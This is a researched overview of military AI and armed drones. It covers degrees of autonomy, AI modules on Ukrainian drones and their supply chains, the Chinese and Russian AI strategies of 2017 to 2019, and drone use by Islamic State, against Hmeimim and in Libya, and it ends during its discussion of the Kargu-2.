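# Military AI as a race between great powers: the stated ambitions of Russia and China and the spread of weapons built from commercial parts

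## What military AI is and what an armed drone is made of

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as spotting a tank in drone footage, sorting intercepted messages or keeping a weapon on a moving target. In 2017 the leaders of Russia and China began to tie national power to AI, and the United States responded with programmes of its own. In the same years armed drones spread to dozens of states and armed groups. Many of these drones were made largely from off-the-shelf parts, meaning parts that anyone can buy, such as motors, batteries, cameras, radios and ordinary chips.

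Writers often fail to distinguish the claim that the great powers are racing each other for military AI from the claim that weapons made from off-the-shelf parts spread fast and are hard to control. CNAS's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank, has "arms race" in its title and mentions the rapid spread of low-cost drones in its second sentence. But that race is between Russia and Ukraine, two countries already at war, and it is weak evidence about whether the United States and China are racing.

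Either claim could be true without the other. If the great powers stopped competing, a militia could still order motors and cameras online. The great powers could also compete over data centres and secret command software without cheap drones spreading any further. Checking for a race means looking at what one government does because of another's programme, while checking for spread means looking at who has the weapons and what they manage to do with them.

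In an arms race, states build up their weapons because of what a rival has built or seems about to build. Two states that buy more drones only because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race. A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own defence make another feel less safe, so that it arms as well. This can happen even if neither state wants a war, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for.

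Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users. It can be measured by counting those who possess the technology or those who can use it effectively, which means repeatedly, in numbers, and with results that matter in a fight. A militia that has once dropped a grenade from a hobby quadcopter counts as a possessor but probably not as an effective user.

### Degrees of autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by remote control, using a live camera picture to find the target and steer the drone into it. In December 2024, Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. No infantry took part, but people were steering the machines from a distance, as Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities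 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

Automation means that a machine carries out steps a human has fixed in advance. For example, when American guided bombs hit bridges in the Vietnam War, a human had already picked the bridge and the bomb only corrected its own fall.

An AI-enabled function is one performed by software that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. On drones, the best-known case is terminal guidance, which steers the weapon over the last part of its flight. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes Ukrainian weapons that still hit their target when jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre.

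An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that warships have carried for decades. It detects incoming missiles and shoots at them faster than a crew could. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the Patriot air-defence system, the Navy's Aegis and the Harpy class of loitering munitions in the same category, at least under set conditions. Autonomy and AI are separate properties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

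These four cases are points on a scale more than separate categories, as Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They define autonomy as the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. It is more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. The yes-or-no question mostly causes confusion, because one speaker has in mind a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation and another has in mind a machine that decides for itself whom to kill.

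This confusion also appears in specialist writing. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Matt Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each.

Law still needs a cutoff somewhere on the scale. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets it at systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That wording may change, because in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. In Geneva, government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked on a similar definition. Their *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) covered weapons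 that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human had set the parameters of the target.

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a characterisation, which Horowitz and Kahn avoid calling a definition. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair said it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He added that planners select the targets when they pick out a particular enemy formation, but the weapon selects them when planners name only a class of targets and the weapon finds its own within that class. This distinction matters a good deal for terminal guidance. On that reading, a drone that follows the truck its pilot locked onto probably falls outside the characterisation, while the same drone sent off with a library of permitted targets probably falls inside.

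### Military AI that is not a weapon

Much of what armies do with AI is desk work. The clearest case is sorting intelligence, because drones and sensors now produce more material than people can look at. Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, takes in tens of terabytes a day, according to Bondar. A Defence Ministry team called Avengers trains models on labelled footage, and the models rank video feeds that show fighting or vehicle movement above feeds of empty fields. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

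Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres, does something similar with sound. Its software filters out the noise of cars, birds and people, then distinguishes between cruise missiles, helicopters and petrol-engined drones. A detection usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the system to recognise it.

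CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* also lists training simulators that adjust to a soldier's weak points and programs that estimate damage from satellite and drone pictures. In logistics, AI is typically used for forecasting, such as predicting which spare parts a unit will run short of. There is much less public evidence about how well such forecasting works in war.

Planning and command support are the uses closest to the weapon itself, and experts disagree about whether the software involved can count as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between deciding to start an operation, finding and approving targets, and using a weapon against them. They argue that software that recommends targets belongs to the middle stage and is not a weapon system, because humans decide whether to act on its recommendations. Bondar and Mande want to count such software as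 a weapon system once it can pick targets and direct weapons without a human, because the software then makes the lethal choice and the drone only carries it out.

They disagree about what the human in the middle really does. A commander who has the time and information to reject a suggestion is making a decision, but approval becomes a formality if suggestions arrive faster than anyone can check them. The Pentagon officially says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Yet NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Pentagon targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

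### The three layers of an armed drone

It helps to consider separately an armed drone's ordinary parts, its AI (which many drones lack) and the organisation that gets it into the air, because they come from different sources and a government that wanted to restrict them would need a different method for each.

The ordinary parts are the frame, motors, propellers, battery, camera, radio and flight controller, the small circuit board that keeps the aircraft stable. None of them contains AI. They are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and a hobbyist's drone has much the same parts, apart from the explosive. Chinese factories dominate the production of these parts. RUSI (2025), the British defence institute, describes Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors as ubiquitous, with production elsewhere emerging slowly. According to the Kyiv Independent, only 5% of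 the firms in a Ukrainian arms makers' association told the association they used no Chinese components, while 40% said they used no American ones.

Ukraine now makes some of its own drone parts. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi reports that 85% of frames and housings are Ukrainian, compared with at most 25% of motors, flight electronics and thermal cameras. These figures slightly overstate the country's independence because they count modules assembled in Ukraine as Ukrainian, even if their components are imported.

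Nobody seems to have published a count of the firms that make such parts, and any count would soon be out of date. Production is more concentrated further up the supply chain. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* puts China's share of lithium processing at roughly two-thirds and its share of graphite for battery anodes above 70%, while a handful of Western plants make the special semiconductors for infrared detectors and some radio amplifiers. A state that controls one of these bottlenecks has leverage over civilian buyers as much as military ones.

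A government can require licences for finished parts, but it is harder to know where they end up. In October 2022 the Chinese firm CUAV Technology announced that it would restrict supplies to both Russia and Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone* nonetheless attributes nearly half the components of one Russian reconnaissance drone to CUAV. The claim comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in making it. But Chinese suppliers do still trade with both sides. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation, describes suppliers who schedule factory visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers never meet.

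The AI part is a small model running on a small processor. Ukrainian firms sell it as a separate module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that fits FPV drones, ground vehicles or gun turrets. The model is trained on labelled pictures to recognise a given kind of vehicle. When it finds one in the camera image, the software keeps the drone on course towards it. Most drones in 2024 had no such module. Ukraine built about 2 million drones that year and, Bondar reports, began buying 10,000 with AI, or one in 200. The share has probably risen since.

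The makers of this layer are mostly software firms and start-ups, which often start with open-source programs for recognising objects in images. The hardware that runs the model is also commercial. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* lists electronics from China, Japan, Ireland and the United States in a Russian drone called the V2U. Again there is no count of suppliers, and a count would be less informative here because entering the business depends more on engineers and data than on having a factory.

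Export licensing can cover the processor, but the software is harder to control because it can be sent as a file. Encryption and the scarcity of good battlefield footage slow imitators down. Ukrainian developers encrypt their programs because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has a large collection of labelled footage and in effect licenses it, letting vetted companies train models on portions of it inside a protected system.

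An armed drone also needs an organisation to operate it. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single FPV strike: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. Others repair, transport and replace the aircraft, and software tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Delta, the system that coordinates this work, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas, and grew one application at a time.

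An army can buy software and hire instructors for this layer, but it has to build the rest itself, and no export licence covers the result. Outsiders can at best estimate it from the number of drone units or the size of training courses. Money alone does not produce it. The Pentagon made its Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026, yet the services went on building their own systems on top of it or beside it. These parallel programmes exist, though Bondar and Mande have reason to emphasise the confusion because they are campaigning for a single shared system.

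A group therefore needs little more than ordinary parts to have a drone, but it needs organisation to use one effectively. AI may reduce how much organisation is needed. Bondar reports that soldiers learn to operate the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual piloting takes extensive practice. If that holds generally, weaker organisations will get more out of their drones. However, her evidence comes largely from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell, and a quickly trained pilot still needs supply, repair and command.

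### Small models on drones and large models in data centres

The model on a drone has little in common with the systems most people now call AI. Large language models, which power chatbots, have billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the most advanced, called frontier models, need data centres full of specialised chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) puts the models Ukraine uses at millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip.

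The difference matters for control because governments can track computing power. Advanced chips come from a concentrated industry and need licences to cross borders, and large data centres are hard to hide. The American export controls of October 2022 therefore defined restricted chips by processing power and connection speed, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Training a model to recognise vehicles from the air takes far fewer operations.

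Gupta and Reddie conclude that rules of this type give false reassurance, since an adversary can get militarily useful AI from specialised data and widely available hardware. They cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Their technical point looks sound, but it is less complete as a judgment of the policy. The executive order dealt with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and the chip controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation broadly, so such rules can achieve some of their aims even if they don't cover drones.

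Large models have military uses, but mostly away from the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear benefit yet from putting a language model inside an autonomous weapon, and showing that it works would take a lot of extra testing. The case for using these models in command posts is stronger. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told reporters in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to get information to commanders faster, NDTV reported. Cutting a rival off from data-centre chips might slow down that kind of software without affecting the rival's drones.

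## What China and Russia said they wanted from AI, 2014–2019

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for new military technology that officials came to call the Third Offset. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's advantages, usually in numbers. Nuclear weapons did this in the 1950s, and guided bombs and stealth aircraft did it from the 1970s. Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, hoped that robotics, autonomy and software for faster decisions would do it again. Hagel justified the programme by pointing to military modernisation in China and Russia.

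In March 2016 AlphaGo, a civilian program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game with far more possible positions than chess. The win was a shock because many specialists had expected it to take another decade.

In June 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese armed forces at CNAS, described how Chinese military thinkers interpreted both events. She said strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) studied American programmes closely and feared falling further behind the United States. They also saw an opportunity, since a new kind of warfare might let a weaker force catch up. AlphaGo impressed them because winning at Go takes long-range judgement that they associate with command, which suggested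 that software might one day help to plan a campaign.

Kania relies largely on what officers and military academics publish, and people who write about future war professionally have some incentive to find it important. But the Chinese government made the main point itself in the State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China’s National Defense in the New Era*, which named "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" as a problem for China's military security.

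An arms race requires countries to react to their rivals' programmes, and worry about the Third Offset is such a reaction. Interest in AlphaGo need not be, because AlphaGo was a commercial laboratory's demonstration that a technology worked, and even a country with no enemies would have had reason to take notice.

### China's 2017 plan

China's central government, the State Council, released its AI strategy, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, on 20 July 2017. The plan set goals for three dates, each with a minimum size for the AI industry.

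| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was about $150 billion. To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by roughly a fifth every year for a decade. The yuan figures are targets for the size of an industry, most of it commercial, rather than a budget. The plan contains no total for state spending, and its section on finance gives the market the leading role, with public money used to attract private investors.

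The State Council said China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and was among the leaders in speech and image recognition. It also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries, with few major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage. It described China's rivals as "the world's major developed countries" and did not single out the United States.

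The plan has a separate section on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve defence, and vice versa. The translators, including Kania, translate the term as "military-civilian integration". The section is the fourth of six main tasks and is ten sentences long, about 160 words in a translation of more than 10,000.

Those ten sentences are fairly general and contain no dates, sums of money or named weapons. The State Council wanted regular communication between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry, which suggests that such contact was patchy in 2017. It wanted civilian scientists to take part in major defence projects, and AI to support command and decision-making, "military deduction" (which probably means war-gaming and simulation) and defence equipment. It also wanted civilian products to use technology from defence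 laboratories, and both sides to share standards and research facilities.

Elsewhere, defence mostly appears as one item in a list. The State Council expected, for instance, that by 2025 AI would be widely used in manufacturing, medicine, cities, agriculture and "national defense construction". It also wrote, in a sentence on overall strategy, that AI should raise the country's defence strength.

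Nearly everything else in the plan is civilian. The State Council asked for smart orchards and fisheries, software for courts, monitoring devices for the elderly, tax relief for start-ups and programming lessons in schools. Internal security gets about as much space as defence, and includes video analysis and biometric identification for policing and counter-terrorism. Some passages that sound military probably are not. The plan describes "swarm intelligence" mainly as large numbers of people collaborating over the internet, rather than as drones attacking together. It treats unmanned aircraft as consumer and commercial products, a field in which the State Council thought Chinese firms already had an advantage.

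Word counts are a poor guide to military importance, however. Work on machine vision for factories can also help a weapon recognise a vehicle, and military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces draw on such work. The State Council also runs only the civilian side of government, while the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which makes its own plans and publishes few of them. The plan is therefore good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted AI for the economy and expected the military to benefit, but it does not show how much the PLA itself intended to do.

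### "Intelligent warfare" in the 2019 white paper

The white paper of July 2019 is closer to the PLA's own thinking. Its best-known line on AI is that war is moving towards "informationized" warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) translates "intelligent" as "intelligentized", which is clumsier but shows that the Chinese word names a process. Specialists call this process intelligentization, meaning making AI central to how armed forces fight.

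Intelligentization follows two earlier stages. Mechanization gave armies engines and armour, and informationization connects them through sensors, computers and networks. According to the white paper, the PLA had "yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needed to improve its informationization, and still lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries".

The government aimed to largely complete mechanization by 2020, modernise the armed forces by 2035 and have "world-class forces" by mid-century. It also wanted to "speed up the development of intelligent military", but set no deadline for this.

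NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, treats the sentence about the horizon as a notable hint that the PLA was becoming aware of a new form of war. The Diplomat treats it as part of a longer development, since China's military strategy of 2015 had already described a worldwide revolution in military affairs that was "proceeding to a new stage". Both interpretations are reasonable. Chinese officials choose the wording of such papers with care, and a new term for the form of war usually matters to the officers who write training manuals and equipment requests. But the sentence is only a forecast and contains no commitment to any weapon or to letting machines decide whom to attack.

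The government also blamed the United States for the growing competition, saying it had "provoked and intensified" it and was seeking "absolute military superiority". Hagel had made the same kind of argument in the other direction five years earlier. One would expect such statements in a security dilemma, but also from two governments that wanted to build up their forces anyway and needed a public reason. One cannot tell which it was from the rhetoric alone.

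### Putin's talk to students

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after the Chinese plan came out, Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a talk to students in the Yaroslavl region. Organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The talk was mainly about choosing a career. The Kremlin published his opening remarks as *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). In them, he told the students that some countries had much larger populations than Russia, that others had better technology and administration, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he was talking about competitors, not enemies.

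Putin's comments on AI are not in those opening remarks and became known through news reports. He said AI was the future of all humankind and brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said, in a widely quoted line, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

The Associated Press, in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), reported that Putin also thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. He predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost to the enemy's would have "no other choice but to surrender". The Moscow Times' *Musk Responds to Putin AI Predictions on Global Dominance* reported his conclusion that Russia had to start work that day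 to avoid ending up at "the back of the line".

Many people took Putin's talk as a threat. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* summarised him as saying that the country that mastered AI would also be the "leader in military might", a phrase that appears in none of the quotations from the talk. Elon Musk replied online that an AI might start a third world war by itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win. Levine (2017) wrote in *Russia, AI, and the future of war* that Putin's reassuring remarks were "lost in the din", and cited a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that traced the reaction to his recent record of destabilising the West. Suspicion was reasonable, because Russia had annexed Crimea three years earlier and Putin's forecast about drones was plainly about winning wars.

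Others took Putin's remark as a warning about what would happen if someone else led in AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, objected that reports of a Russian plan to take over the world with AI were "not quite what he said". Meyer compared Putin's concern about monopoly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that the first developer of a very powerful AI could leave all competitors behind.

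Putin's earlier remark makes more sense as a warning, which also fits what he said later. According to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019), he repeated the idea at a meeting on AI in May 2019 in terms that are harder to misread, saying that anyone who had "a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence" would rule the world.

But this kind of warning isn't especially reassuring, because a leader who believes that the winner will rule the world has a strong reason to avoid coming second, even if he has no wish to rule it himself. The offer to share is also weaker than it sounds. It depended on Russia taking the lead, which was unlikely, and Putin compared it to the way Russia shares nuclear technology, which means selling reactors abroad but not sharing warheads.

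The remark mattered whichever reading is right. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits it with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". Western officials who wanted more money for military AI could now open their case with a quotation from the Russian president.

### Russia's national strategy of October 2019

Russia had no national AI strategy when Putin gave this talk and did not adopt one for another two years. By then it was virtually the only large country without one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), which names German Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, as one of the driving forces behind the strategy. When Putin previewed the strategy in May 2019, he called for "technological sovereignty" and also for protecting intellectual property and civil rights, which Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints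 about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) described as somewhat surprising.

Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 in the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019). The strategy sets goals for 2024 and 2030 but includes almost no numbers. The decree left the government to set numerical targets in a later action plan. By 2024, Russian scientists were to publish significantly more AI papers and receive more citations, and significantly more people were to have AI skills. The most demanding goal for that year was to develop Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world. By 2030, those chips were to be widely on sale in Russia and abroad, Russian software firms were to be among the leaders of the world market, and the shortage of specialists was to have ended.

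One aim of basic research was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many different problems as a person can. This was unusual for a government strategy in 2019. Commercial language is more typical of the document. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* reports that when Putin presented the strategy, he forecast that the world market for products using AI would grow almost 17-fold by 2024, to roughly $500 billion. The decree's forecast was growth from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion in 2024, or about 6.5-fold. The two forecasts may use different definitions of the market, but the gap shows how loosely Russian officials handled such numbers.

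The decree also repeats the earlier worry about monopoly, now in economic terms. It accuses the few leading participants in the world AI market of putting up barriers to everyone else to secure their dominance, and it proposes relying mainly on Russian technology in response. This supports the view that Putin meant his 2017 remark partly as a complaint about being shut out.

The strategy does not mention the armed forces. National security is one goal among several, alongside living standards and a competitive economy, and the closest the strategy comes to weapons is listing robotics and unmanned vehicles as fields that use AI. One of its basic principles rules out using AI to harm people intentionally, which, taken literally, would have barred the defence ministry from building any AI-enabled weapon.

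The ministry evidently did not think the principle applied to it. In November 2019, a month after the decree, Russian media cited the ministry on a new decision-making system for the armed forces. RUSSOFT's *Artificial intelligence IQ Over 9,000* (2019) describes software that would gather text, video and graphics during combat and propose courses of action, starting with the one most likely to work. The Russian military was therefore pursuing AI separately, and the national strategy contains very little about that work.

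### What these texts can prove about intent

A leader's remark is easy to make and binds nobody, and often there is no way to tell whether he believes it or only wants listeners to believe it. Repetition makes this a little easier to judge. Putin's worry about monopoly appears in two talks and a decree over two years, so it was probably more than a remark made for schoolchildren. His forecast about drones concerned war in general and doesn't show how many drones Russia was then buying.

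Plans are better evidence because officials have to act on them. The State Council put an office in the science ministry in charge of its plan and asked for annual assessments, and Putin told his government to report to him every year. Outsiders can also check dated goals later, which gives a government some reason not to promise things it doesn't intend to attempt. But plans don't show that a country can reach its goals. The Carnegie Endowment thought Russia had no chance of catching up with the United States and China even if it made AI its highest priority, though it might lead in certain areas. A civilian plan may also leave out work on weapons, as the Russian combat software shows.

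White papers are the nearest thing to military doctrine that China publishes, but they are not the instructions its commanders follow. The government said it wrote the 2019 paper to help "the international community better understand China’s national defense", so the paper's promises that China will never threaten anyone are weak evidence. Its admissions of weakness are more believable because armed forces rarely like making them, but even these could be meant to win a larger budget at home or make China look harmless abroad.

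Few public budget figures exist for these years, though budgets ought to be the strongest evidence of what each country wanted. Neither the Chinese plan nor the Russian decree includes a total, and both countries keep most of their military AI spending secret. In late 2017 Russian officials planned to spend about $419 million on AI research by 2020, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia to develop national AI roadmap in 2019*. A revision in October 2018 nearly doubled the sum, but under the heading "Digital Technologies", which may well cover more than AI. In May 2019 Deputy Prime Minister Maksim Akimov said a federal AI project might cost around $1.3 billion over six years if the government approved it, as TASS reported in *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

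That would be a little over $200 million a year. The decree put world investment in AI at about $40 billion by 2017. The Russian sum seems too small for someone who literally believed that the leader in AI would rule the world. Perhaps Putin was exaggerating, or he expected Sberbank and other companies to provide most of the money, or the larger sums were in a defence budget that outsiders cannot see.

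## Commercial drones reach armed groups and smaller states, 2014–2021

Armed groups and smaller states were already acquiring armed drones while officials in Beijing and Moscow were drafting AI strategies. Nearly all of these drones flew without AI, either steered by a pilot or following a preset route. Islamic State and the attackers of a Russian air base in Syria used consumer drones or ordinary parts. The drones used in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh were military products that one government had sold or sent to another, so those two wars are evidence about the arms trade more than about off-the-shelf parts.

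### A prediction from 2015

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A day later, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the cheap Soviet rifle used in wars around the world. It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly, hard-to-get materials. Once one major military power pushed ahead, the others would follow, and all of them could mass-produce the weapons cheaply. The weapons would eventually reach the black market, and from there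 terrorists, dictators and warlords.

The signatories left out remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", so the drones over Mosul neither confirm nor refute their forecast. The drones do support the premise about materials, since building or buying a quadcopter requires nothing rare. But the signatories expected weapons to reach terrorists after an arms race, whereas Islamic State bought its drones from ordinary sellers, which required no prior race between great powers.

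### Islamic State around Mosul, 2016–2017

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, first killed with a drone in October 2016. Two Kurdish soldiers were examining the aircraft when a bomb hidden inside it exploded, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point. In January 2017 the group released a video of its quadcopters dropping small bombs on vehicles and people. That spring, during the battle for Mosul, it carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria.

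General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day in early 2017 when Islamic State flew 70 drones and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. At one point 12 were overhead, and the only available response was small-arms fire. Most of the 70 were probably not dropping bombs, because Islamic State made only about 100 bombing flights in a month. It also used drones to scout, film propaganda and direct other weapons.

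Military officials believed the bombs killed more than a dozen people, in a battle that killed thousands. The number of injured is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but he also quotes a Mosul surgeon who said in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties every day. At that rate, one hospital would have treated about 300 people in a month, so either the rate lasted only a few days or the overall estimate is too low. Rassler puts more weight on the fear the drones caused and on the United States' inability to keep hobby aircraft away from the soldiers it was supporting, even though its jets controlled the sky.

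Islamic State and its agents bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers ran one buying network through front companies in Wales and elsewhere. Between October 2014 and August 2015 it ordered drone parts and other electronics from at least nine American and Canadian firms. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, used serial numbers to find the sellers of nine quadcopters recovered from the battlefield. None of those sellers had supplied the brothers, which suggests that several networks were buying at once. In December 2015 an American strike killed one brother, and police in several countries arrested his associates. Islamic State began its drone bombing campaign after that.

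The Islamic State had to organize its drone program as well as buy the drones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* introduces 21 internal documents recovered in Mosul, including forms, filled in during 2015, that have pre-flight and post-flight checklists and boxes for the type of mission. The group also held territory, where its workshops and factories already made rockets and mortars to standard specifications. It lost Mosul in July 2017, and by September reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven that month.

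The evidence on supply is strong because much of it comes from court records, company registers and the group's own paperwork. The figures for attacks and casualties are weaker because Rassler had to rely on press reports and officers' statements. He also warns that the group edited its videos carefully.

### The attack on Hmeimim, January 2018

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made drones flew towards two Russian military sites in western Syria. Ten headed for the Hmeimim air base and three for the naval facility at Tartus, according to a Russian defence ministry statement reproduced in The War Zone's *Russia says January 5th attack on its Syrian air base*. The ministry said its electronic warfare units had stopped six and its Pantsir air-defence systems had shot down seven. It reported no casualties or damage. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, says the attackers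 launched from up to 100 kilometres away and failed because the Russians detected the drones early.

The ministry also said it had recovered pre-programmed flight routes from captured drones. If so, the drones were automated but contained nothing one would call AI.

Russian officers claimed that the militants could not have built such drones without help from a technically advanced country. They first hinted that the United States had helped and, after the Pentagon denied it, that Ukraine had. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an investigation by a team that checks official claims against public evidence, found the claim unconvincing because all the parts were on sale online. Daily Beast journalists had also found home-made drones for sale in a rebel arms market on social media in Syria's Idlib province.

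Nearly everything known about the outcome comes from the ministry, which had a reason to advertise a success. An earlier attack on Hmeimim, on 31 December, had killed two soldiers. The ministry blamed "armed saboteurs" and denied that Russia had lost any aircraft. According to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *A series of attacks against the Russian bases in Hmeymim and Tartus* (2018), the Russian newspaper Kommersant treated the attack as much more serious and reported that Russian air defences had malfunctioned for the first time in Syria. DFRLab notes that The Wall Street Journal argued that the militants had used drones in both attacks. If the Journal was right, the militants' drones may have got through once, before the defenders were ready, and failed a few days later.

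### Libya and the Kargu-2, 2020

In April 2019 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's internationally recognised government. By the end of the year neither side could advance. The government had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, but Haftar's forces easily shot them down with Pantsir systems supplied by the United Arab Emirates. Turkey then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, jamming equipment, artillery and military advisers. The government went on the offensive on 27 March 2020 and drove Haftar's forces from Tripoli by early June.

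The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) informed the Security Council about breaches of an arms embargo. Its paragraph 63 became famous because of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, which is a drone that can wait in the air for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. According to the report, large combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The report added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

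Journalists reported on the passage about two months later. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021), for example, said that, according to the panel, Turkey had likely used the Kargu-2 "against human targets for the first time".

The panel did not write that this was the first time. People were presumably among the targets, since the panel was describing an army in retreat, but paragraph 63 mentions no death caused by a Kargu-2 and describes no individual strike. The panel's use of "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. In the next paragraph, it writes more firmly that large drones and autonomous weapons both continually harassed the retreating units, so it did claim that the autonomous weapons took part in the fighting. It did not establish how much of the targeting was autonomous. A munition that needs no radio link may be searching for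 its own target, or may only be finishing an attack on a vehicle an operator has already chosen.

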